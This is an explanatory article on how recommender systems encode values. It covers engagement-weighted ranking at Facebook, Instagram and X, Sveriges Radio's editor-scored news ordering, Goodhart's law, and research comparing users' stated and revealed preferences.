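# How recommender systems can encode stakeholder values and be revised over time

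## What does a recommender optimise, and where do values enter?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a set too large to look through. Such systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube, build Spotify playlists and suggest products on Amazon. Unlike search engines, they don't require a query, so the operator has almost complete control over what appears. Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale online system in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

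A recommender's objective is the quantity its engineers build it to maximise. On most social media platforms, the core of that objective is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Narayanan argues that a company may care about advertising revenue, whether users come back and perhaps civic goals, but has no good way to connect these to the decision to show one post to one person at one moment. Engagement, by contrast, provides feedback on every post. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, and proxies have side effects. For example, before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time.

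*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2024) is a synthesis by academics and staff of companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. It defines engagement as a set of ordinary user behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or somebody else. The definition does not specify who benefits or how strong the correlation is.

### From billions of items to one feed

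No operator has the computing power to examine every item for every visit, so large systems narrow the choice in stages. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Meta (2023) describes the later stages for Explore, the part of Instagram for discovering new posts. Several sources each select hundreds of candidates. Some sources are simple rules, such as choosing trending posts. Others use two neural networks, one to convert a user's record into a list of numbers and one to do the same for each post. Training pushes a user's numbers close to those of the posts that the user engages with, and posts whose numbers are near the user's become candidates. A lightweight model then selects the best 100 of the few thousand candidates, and a heavier model predicts how likely the user is to click on each, like it or ask to see fewer posts of its kind. A formula combines these predictions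 into a single score for each post. Finally, the system reranks the scored list, for instance by pushing down potentially harmful posts or separating posts from the same author.

The main Instagram feed works in a similar way. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, the system gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, narrows them to about 700 and scores about 500. The main predictions Meta lists include whether the person will skip the post, send it to a friend, turn the sound on, or spend more than ten seconds on the first post of the session. Another is how likely the person is to "enjoy" a post. Enjoyment is a value, and the system estimates it from likes, comments, reshares and time spent.

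Values can enter at each stage of the funnel, but the early stages limit the later ones because a post that retrieval misses is never scored. Meta trains its retrieval networks to predict engagement, so if it changed only the final formula, say to favour informative posts, it would still be choosing from posts selected partly for predicted engagement.

### A worked example

The final formula is usually a weighted sum. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, a number that sets how much the prediction counts, and adds up the results:

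Score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(report) × P(report)

Meta's published formula for Explore has this form, with the "see less" term subtracted. X also describes the score behind its For You feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The table uses two invented posts, with a like counting 1 and a report −20. Only the reply weight differs between the last two columns.

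| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

With the higher reply weight, post A earns 0.10 from likes and 0.50 from replies and loses 0.20 to reports. It ranks above post B, which is more likely to be liked and a tenth as likely to be reported. With a reply weight of 2, B ranks first. The two posts tie at a weight of exactly 7, so choosing a higher weight means choosing to put A first. The posts and predictions are the same in both columns, and only the reply weight differs. That weight reflects someone's view of how much a reply is worth relative to a like or a report, which depends on whether they see replies as conversation or as quarrelling. More data would make the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it would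 not determine the right weight.

Tuning the weights automatically still requires human judgement. Meta tunes its weights partly by Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that tries settings on live traffic and homes in on those that do best. But engineers first have to choose which metric to raise and how far others may fall. They now exercise their judgement in setting this target and its thresholds instead of the weights, which is probably harder for an outsider to see.

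Designers also choose whether to add predictions together or combine them in another way. For another Instagram system, Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020) gives a formula that multiplies the probability of a like by the probability that the person will *not* reject the post, after raising each to a power. When the two are multiplied, near-certain rejection pulls the score towards zero however likely a like is, whereas in a sum a high enough probability of a like can outweigh the likely rejection.

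There is some evidence of how engagement weights affect real feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and scored the posts in their feeds on the same standard psychological scale. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that anger them, which the system counts as interest. The study uses survey answers to measure what people care about, which is disputable because stated values, like engagement, capture only part of what people want. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimising for engagement simply gives people what they prefer. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*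 (2025) likewise describes engagement-driven feeds as "not value-neutral".

### Whose values?

A stakeholder is anyone the recommendations affect, not only the user. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) groups stakeholders by their relationship to the system. On a music service, the listener is the consumer of recommendations and the performing artist is a provider of items. A songwriter who collects royalties is upstream of the artist. The owner of a concert hall is downstream of the listener, because what people hear affects which tickets they buy. The streaming company has its own interests. Third parties may never use the system but still have a claim on it. For example, a government agency that polices discrimination in hiring has a claim on a job recommender.

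These people want different things. The listener wants enjoyment, and perhaps to learn something about music. The artist wants income and recognition. The company wants revenue and loyal subscribers, and it may earn more by pushing songs that are already popular, which makes it harder for other musicians to find an audience. Abdollahpouri (2020) points out in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* that favouring hits can hurt both artists and listeners, because little-known artists lose exposure and listeners' recommendations drift away from their own tastes. Companies seldom discuss these trade-offs in public. Burke and colleagues found an exception at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where Spotify says that the cost of content, or whether it can make money from that content, may influence what it recommends.

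They also simulate the conflict. A system that recommends only items with a predicted rating above 4.9 out of 5 pleases the consumer but leaves the seller few profitable items to recommend. With a threshold of 3.0, the system finds more profitable items, but people turn them down. Profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5, which is best for the seller, but a consumer with a say would have set it higher.

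A value is what stakeholders consider important, before anyone turns it into a measurement. Stray, Halevy and colleagues listed 32 values, drawing on earlier lists, the research literature and a workshop with about 40 participants.

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | usefulness; control; agency and autonomy |
| Well-being | well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community; recognition; self-expression; care and empathy; personal growth; inspiration; entertainment |
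| Legal and human rights | privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness; accessibility; transparency; accountability |
| Public discourse | accuracy; diversity; knowledge; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | safety and security |
| Societal values | progress; labour; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

Almost all the workshop participants lived in the United States. The organisers tried to offset this by adding work on global virtues, the feminist ethic of care and African philosophy, and they do not claim that the list is universal. A system also cannot serve every value on the list at once. Free expression conflicts with safety, since some speech threatens other people. Control can conflict with health, as when a user asks for dieting videos and the system, able to infer that the user has an eating disorder, must either refuse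 or comply. The list gives people terms for discussing such conflicts, but it does not rank the values, so it cannot settle them.

### From a value to a number

A recommender cannot use values such as "recognition" or "community" directly. Burke and colleagues connect values to metrics through goals. A value is general and may apply anywhere, a goal is what that value means for a particular stakeholder on a particular service, and a metric is a measurable proxy for the goal.

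In their music example, an artist values connection with listeners, and also income. The goal is to build an audience. The artist's existing audience, A, is everyone who played the artist's songs more than a threshold number of times in a period such as a month. The number of people outside A who were recommended one of the songs and listened to the end is n. The metric is n divided by the size of A.

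If a newcomer has 200 regular listeners and the service brings in 50 new people who finish a song, the newcomer scores 50/200, or 0.25. A star with two million regular listeners and 20,000 new ones scores 0.01, although the service has introduced the star to 400 times as many people. Dividing by the existing audience favours small artists, so the choice to divide is a judgement about fairness, though whoever made it may well have thought of it as arithmetic. The monthly window, the threshold and the requirement of a complete listen are also judgements. Burke and colleagues call the metric speculative and warn that a high score does not prove that the audience is growing, because a person may finish one song and never return. They propose having artists check whether the metric reflects what those artists care about.

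Metrics can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. If older people read more slowly, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues suppose in one example, a measure based on time spent on a page will overstate their satisfaction. Once a metric guides consequential decisions, people also adapt to it, as teachers do when high-stakes exams lead them to teach to the test.

### How companies change an objective

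In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) reviewed cases in which companies had changed a recommender to serve some value, and found a common sequence. The first step is identification, in which designers notice a bad outcome and form a concept of it, such as "clickbait". They then operationalise the concept by working out a procedure for finding instances of it. For clickbait, companies including Yahoo and Facebook at first used dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list. Most large systems later turned to classifiers, models that assign labels to items, trained on headlines that people had marked as clickbait. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues report that the classifiers worked better than hand-made measures alone, and attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

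The last step, adjustment, can happen at three points. During training, engineers can add the prevalence of clickbait to what the model learns to reduce. At launch, managers can track prevalence as a main metric and favour product changes that lower it. When serving recommendations, the system can remove or demote items that the classifier has labelled. A value applied at launch is part of the company's rules for approving changes, so somebody who read only the ranking code would miss it.

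Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe the internal negotiations behind a ranking change, using the example of a news service that decides to show more diverse articles. Raters judge whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several perspectives, a model learns from their answers, and the team tests the new ranking on a small group of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If the change survives, the team may set a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes may reduce diversity. The account relies heavily on the contributors' experience at large platforms, since companies publish little about the process. It also starts after somebody has chosen diversity as the value to promote, and they call that choice a major open problem.

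Stray, Vendrov and colleagues criticise how companies currently make that choice. They argue that companies react to problems one at a time, often once they are widespread, and that each round of user research, metric design and classifier training takes months if not years. Fixing one problem may also cause another. Optimising for time in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Worse, designers address only the problems they notice, which favours problems that affect them and their friends, as well as their own moral views. The argument rests on a handful of well-known cases, and nobody has counted the problems that designers overlooked. It is consistent, though, with a study that Burke and colleagues cite, in which industry practitioners said they had little room to consult stakeholders widely even when they thought it worthwhile.

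Researchers and companies have tried four main ways of setting the objective, which differ in who identifies what matters. Staff can write the rules and weights by hand. A model can learn from people's feedback, such as survey answers or labels on examples. Stakeholders can design the objective themselves, as the donors, drivers and recipients of one volunteer food-delivery service did. Or each user can use controls to set the weights for their own feed.

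## How do hand-set rules and weights encode values, and where do they fail?

A hand-set rule is a weight, filter or formula that a person chooses rather than one that a model learns from data. The simplest rule for a feed is to show the newest posts first. A study summarised by Nature Asia (2026) compared this ordering with X's ranked feed. Most large systems combine rules with trained models, and staff decide how much each of a model's predictions counts, what to leave out and how to reorder the results.

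### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook.

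To quantify the goal, Facebook created a points system for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It used the points to measure success and ranked posts in the News Feed to maximize them.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, ten significant comments added as many points as 300 likes, whether the commenters were consoling somebody or insulting each other.

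Facebook put together the first version of these numbers in just over a month, according to an internal note of 21 December 2017 quoted by CNN Business. Staff had asked how they could use rigorous research to weigh a like against a comment in so little time. A spokeswoman told CNN that a significant amount of research had led to MSI and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

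The data scientists put much of the blame on reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," researchers wrote in internal memos. One term in the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could rise because strangers down the chain were likely to argue about it, which has little to do with bringing friends and family together.

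Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of the new weights. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, who had a commercial interest in the matter, emailed Facebook to complain that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Nobody seems to have checked the party's estimate against its posts, though parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint that the new weights rewarded attacks.

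Facebook revised the objective piecemeal. In spring 2020 it reduced downstream MSI for civic and health information, after early tests showed that doing so also reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. In an April 2020 memo, she quoted Zuckerberg's reply: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had begun as a stand-in for well-being, but by then a proposal to reduce false and divisive content had to avoid lowering it. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

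In 2016, Facebook introduced five new reactions beside the like, including anger. Merrill and Oremus (2021) revealed in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook used these reactions as ranking signals. Each counted five times as much as a like because Facebook thought it showed a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. Data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an extract of the Post's story in Machine Learning Times.

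Facebook at one point counted an anger reaction four times as much as a like, according to an internal message reproduced by the Brazilian site Canal Meio. Staff proposed cutting the weight of the reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. One employee wrote that caution had won, and that Facebook had avoided distinguishing between emotions. By January 2020 it had decided to lower the weight of all the reactions but keep them equal, and during that year it cut them to one and a half likes. Editing the number can't have been hard, but agreeing that anger should count for less was slow, because that meant taking a position on which feelings users ought to have.

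### What X published, and what it held back

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights from leaked documents. Twitter, now X, published some of its own in 2023. Social Media Today listed Twitter's positive weights, and PostEverywhere, which sells posting tools, lists the two negative ones.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| User replies and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| User replies | 13.5 |
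| User opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| User opens the conversation and replies or likes | 11 |
| User opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| User reposts | 1 |
| User likes | 0.5 |
| User watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| User gives negative feedback, such as "show less often" | −74 |
| User reports the post | −369 |

In *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a developer who writes as ernests points out that each weight in the main code was an adjustable parameter with a placeholder value of zero and a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000. Twitter could change any of them without deploying new software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the company had already updated the published file once, and warned that the table would stay useful only if Twitter kept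 it current.

In January 2026 X released the code of a rebuilt system. In the documentation, which it updated on 15 May, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers devise to help a model make predictions. For example, X's older repository, *the-algorithm*, includes a service that counts how many of the accounts a person follows have liked posts by a given author. The new system has no such counts. Instead, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, learns to predict what the user will do from their history of likes, replies and shares.

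The claim is about how X predicts behaviour, not how it decides what that behaviour is worth. The May documentation lists 15 predictions, including likes, replies, clicks, follows, blocks and reports. In the weighted sum, actions such as likes have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. People chose which predictions to include and which sign to give each weight. The list doesn't include a prediction of whether the user will come away better informed.

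People also wrote the filters. Before scoring, X removes posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted. After scoring, another filter removes spam and gore. A separate "author diversity" step lowers the scores of additional posts by the same person, because the ranking model scores each post independently and doesn't account for how much of the feed comes from one author.

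The January release left out the sizes of the weights (PPC Land, 2026), and the May documentation also gives the formula without numbers. In the previous section's worked example, posts A and B change places when the reply weight passes 7, so a reader who had X's formula and even its predictions could not have told which post would come first. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised a new release every four weeks, but the only update listed in the May documentation came almost four months after the first release.

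X published the weights on 13 August 2026 (Relevant Audience, *X publishes more of its ranking code*, 2026). The most detailed account is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who went through the code with the help of AI. The list now contains about sixty predictions. A like still counts 0.5, a reply counts 5, copying a post's link counts 20 and a report counts −234. Social Media Today's summary of a Business Insider reporter's reading gives the same figures for replies and copied links.

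The blogger explains that the weight on reports multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made. Readers were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 and the chance of a report subtracts 0.0234, so the two almost cancel. According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Each weight thus mixes a judgement of importance with a correction for rarity, and nobody can separate the two without knowing how often each action occurs.

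Several more rules act on the sum, and most of them express a value fairly directly.

- **Variety.** An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. The figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked.
- **Chosen connections.** Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow.
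- **Newcomers.** The system can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.
- **Conversation between friends.** When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

X added another filter to comply with Brazilian electoral law. It removes certain posts from recommendations, and the engineers quoted the statute in a code comment above it.

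### Editors who score the news

Facebook and X assign weights to what the audience does, while Sveriges Radio, Sweden's national public broadcaster, assigns points to the story itself. Zachrison (2020), then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, described the system in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*. Reporters file each story as an audio clip of a minute or two, and the duty editor rates it in three ways before publication.

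The editor first rates the size of the story as "extraordinary", "large", "standard" or "light". The editor then considers what Sveriges Radio calls SR values: whether the story comes from a community that journalists rarely cover, includes the voices of people affected, comes from a reporter on location, conveys strong emotion, uses sound well or grew out of a dialogue with listeners. Lastly, the editor gives the story a life span, which is short for traffic news and long for an investigation. Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* adds that editors work from checklists, with questions such as whether the news affects many people and whether the broadcaster is the first to report it.

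The software combines the ratings into a score, which determines the story's place in the broadcaster's app and on its websites. The score begins to fall as soon as the story is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with high SR values might start with 25 points and lead the playlist, and a couple of hours later a fresh standard story overtakes it. If, for illustration, scores fall by 4 points an hour and the standard story is published two hours later with 18 points, the older story has 17 by then and loses the lead. If scores fell by 2 points an hour, it would have 21 and stay ahead. The rate of decline determines how much importance weighs relative to freshness, so it is as much an editorial choice as the ratings are.

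Local desks rate their own stories. Zachrison argues that they know their audiences best and that leaving the ratings to them should reduce a bias towards the big cities. The broadcaster's 26 local newsrooms began to rely on the automatic ordering in September 2020. Until then, editors had ordered stories by hand across about 40 playlists and websites, so the order depended on who was at the desk that day.

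According to Zachrison, the broadcaster's evaluation found that the system encouraged reporters to leave the office more often. He also admits that desks rated most stories "standard". When most stories get the same rating, freshness probably determines most of their order. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) reports a later analysis of 32,600 clips, in which stories rated highly on both news value and SR values had 30 to 40% more listening. But a high score also moves a clip up the playlist, so its position may explain some of the difference.

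Independent researchers have studied how the scoring affected the newsroom. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography covering 2018 to 2023, found that it turned the broadcaster's duty to be distinctive into something staff could act on. *Managing Public Service*, which draws on observation and interviews with managers, found that the project also produced data about journalists' work, which managers wanted for various purposes. These findings are in some tension, because a desk that knows its ratings may end up in a management report has a reason to rate its own stories generously.

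Scoring by hand also takes an editor's time for every story. A group of European public service newsrooms has tried using a large language model to read the stories instead. Their Public Service Algorithm, as YEP News describes it, helps editors find articles that are relevant across borders, offer constructive answers, include voices that audiences seldom hear, or provide in-depth analysis. People still choose and define these four values, but the model checks each article against them.

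### The case for fixed rules

A written rule gives people something specific to argue about. At Sveriges Radio, editors ask why an investigation that took months received only a "standard" rating, and what would make it "large". At Facebook, staff could identify downstream MSI as the source of a problem, reduce its weight for health and civic posts, and measure the difference. If Facebook had trained one model to produce the final ranking directly, staff would have had no such term to adjust. People outside a company can also write rules, as the drivers, donors and recipients of the food-delivery service did.

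Rules are also quick to change. An engineer can alter a weight in one day and restore it the next if the result is bad, whereas Stray and colleagues found that building a classifier for a new problem can take months.

Publishing a recommender's rules and weights informs users and helps critics hold the operator to account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's reading of the 2023 weights showed users that negative feedback counts heavily, so it is worth taking a little time to tell the system what they don't want. If X states that every author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, critics could point to an exception for a favoured account as a breach of that rule.

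The commitment only holds if the published rules are the ones in use. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted this, and several suspected that the company boosts Musk's own posts. They couldn't check, because nobody outside X can compare the code with the running system. In NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a researcher saw no sign that the code released in 2023 was inauthentic, but he thought it taught outsiders little without the model's parameters and data. X partly addressed the objection with its August release, when it began letting people who post regularly download a record of the labels its systems have put on their account and posts. Users who trust the file can see what X did to their own posts, but not whether it treated other people's more favorably.

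### Goodhart's law and the people who adapt

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This can happen in a recommender in two ways, and the first doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour.

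Suppose that some comments on a post come from friendly conversation and the rest from quarrelling, and that the two counts are independent and follow the same distribution. A post with 40 more comments than average then has, on expectation, 20 extra comments of each kind, so ranking by comments favours quarrels as much as friendly conversation. Now suppose instead that quarrels occasionally run to thousands of comments while friendly exchanges rarely pass fifty. Nearly every post at the top of the ranking will be a quarrel, even if the comment count tracks friendly conversation quite well among ordinary posts. Testing the count as a proxy for friendly conversation on ordinary posts before launch would not reveal this problem.

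The second way hand-set weights fail is that creators learn what the ranking rewards. The Polish party that turned to negative posts was responding to Facebook's weights, and parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but in the end used what worked. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Once creators adapt, the weights affect which posts get made as well as how they are ordered, so restoring the old weights doesn't immediately bring the old kinds of posts back.

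Publishing the weights makes it easier for people to tailor their posts to them. Within weeks of X's August release, Social Media Today was passing on the Business Insider reporter's advice about what to post, including the high value of a copied link. Secrecy offers only limited protection. The Polish and Spanish parties worked out what Facebook rewarded by watching which of their posts did well. Users had no such figures to study, so they knew less than the people trying to reach them.

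Adapting to a score can be beneficial. When reporters at Sveriges Radio learned that editors gave points for reporting from communities, they went out and did it, as the broadcaster wanted. A reporter can earn those points with one token interview, but an editor who knows the area reads the story before scoring it and may notice. Facebook gave 30 points for a significant comment without anybody judging whether the conversation was meaningful. The Swedish score is harder to game largely because a person applies it, which also makes it impractical for billions of posts.

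### Exceptions accumulate

A weight applies everywhere unless someone writes an exception. MSI gave a comment on a photograph of a newborn the same points as a comment on a post about abortion. Nieman Lab cites a 2019 report that MSI had pushed up divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns. Facebook responded by making exceptions for civic and health content, and for a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. The same weights can also affect groups of users differently. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the study of X users' values described earlier found more ragebait in the feeds of self-described Democrats, though the cause is unclear.

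Each exception may be sensible, but together they become hard to follow. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes a system that used more than 10,000 variables and that Facebook constantly adjusted. An average post scored a few hundred points, and some scored a billion. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the newsletter writer helloai compares Twitter's 2023 code, which had hundreds of hand-engineered features, to a city that different teams had built in layers over a decade. X later removed much of this. Its May documentation described 15 predictions, but three months later it published about sixty weights and a series of adjustments to the total score. Some of the increase may reflect fuller disclosure rather than new rules.

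The rules also combine to produce effects that no one necessarily chose. Under the August figures, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%, so a second post from such an account keeps about 47%. It needs a raw score more than twice as high to tie with the first original post from an account the user follows. An engineer who changed the 62.5% figure only to stop one author from filling the feed would also change how hard it is for accounts the user doesn't follow to reach that user.

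## How can a recommender learn values from people's feedback?

A company that doesn't want to decide by hand how much a reply is worth can fit a model to people's feedback. Behaviour is the most plentiful feedback, and a company that relies on it assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Those choices often differ from people's stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked. Someone may watch videos for an hour and wish afterwards that they had gone to bed, but the log records only an hour of watch time.

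### When longer sessions are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In their model, even a platform designed only to make users happy makes mistakes, because it measures how long people stay but not what they get from staying.

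The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
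- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user carries on without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

At first system 2 is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives:

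Expected value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The table uses invented figures, with v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.923 | 0.50 | 14 | 5.5 |
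| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen the session from 11 items to 14. One makes the user better off and the other much worse off, but the platform can't tell which has happened from session length alone. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, sessions keep growing until the visit is worth nothing to the user. Just past that point the user quits, which would explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

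Moreish items may also be more valuable. If v̄ in this example started at 1.5 and rose by half of p, raising p would both lengthen sessions and benefit the user until p reached about 0.55. From there to about 0.9, sessions would keep getting longer while the user's benefit fell.

The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that users can accurately estimate what an average visit is worth to them. Counting only system 2's preferences is a moral judgement. Someone who thinks impulsive pleasures also count would give the second phase of the session some value.

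### The case for trusting choices

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that people spend time on what they choose but give up almost nothing when they answer a survey. In their answers, people may describe who they would like to be, such as someone who reads foreign news and never looks at gossip. An operator that follows these answers may serve an ideal that its users don't live by.

On this view, a change that makes people use a platform less probably makes them worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this inference in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them, removing 7% of posts, comments and replies. That group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, saw 27% fewer advertisements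 there and spent more time on sites such as Reddit.

In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts in a future task. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off. The researchers found no such difference for a post that was profane but not hateful, and participants thought it more entertaining than the clean version. Clicks therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether people benefit from seeing hateful posts, though perhaps not profane ones.

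Stated preferences can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news interests that 698 people had listed in their profiles with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was on their list. But on average, only 23% of the categories in either their list or their most-clicked categories were in both. A recommender that followed the lists would have missed much of what these people read.

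Asking people about particular items works better. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) asked members of the film site MovieLens to guess how they would rate specific films. A member's single guess predicted their later rating of a film better than all the recommender's signals combined, and adding the guesses to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the news study scored statements by how well they matched clicks, while the film study scored its predictors by how well they matched a later statement. Each measure favours the kind of evidence it uses as the standard. A company must decide what it wants to predict before it can judge which kind is better, and it can't use data to settle that choice.

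Researchers must also judge what counts as a gap between stated and revealed preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts in a mock feed, and divided a budget of coins among the types of content they wanted to see. The researchers recorded a gap when somebody engaged with low-quality news but gave that type one coin or none. This measure counts a comment mocking a bad headline as a revealed preference for that headline.

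### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of preference on real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary.

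| Measure | Engagement feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

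Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so their behaviour favoured it. When asked, they favoured it only slightly overall, and they preferred the newest-first feed for political tweets. Both feeds depend on whom a person follows, so the choice of whom to follow can't alone explain the extra anger in the engagement feed.

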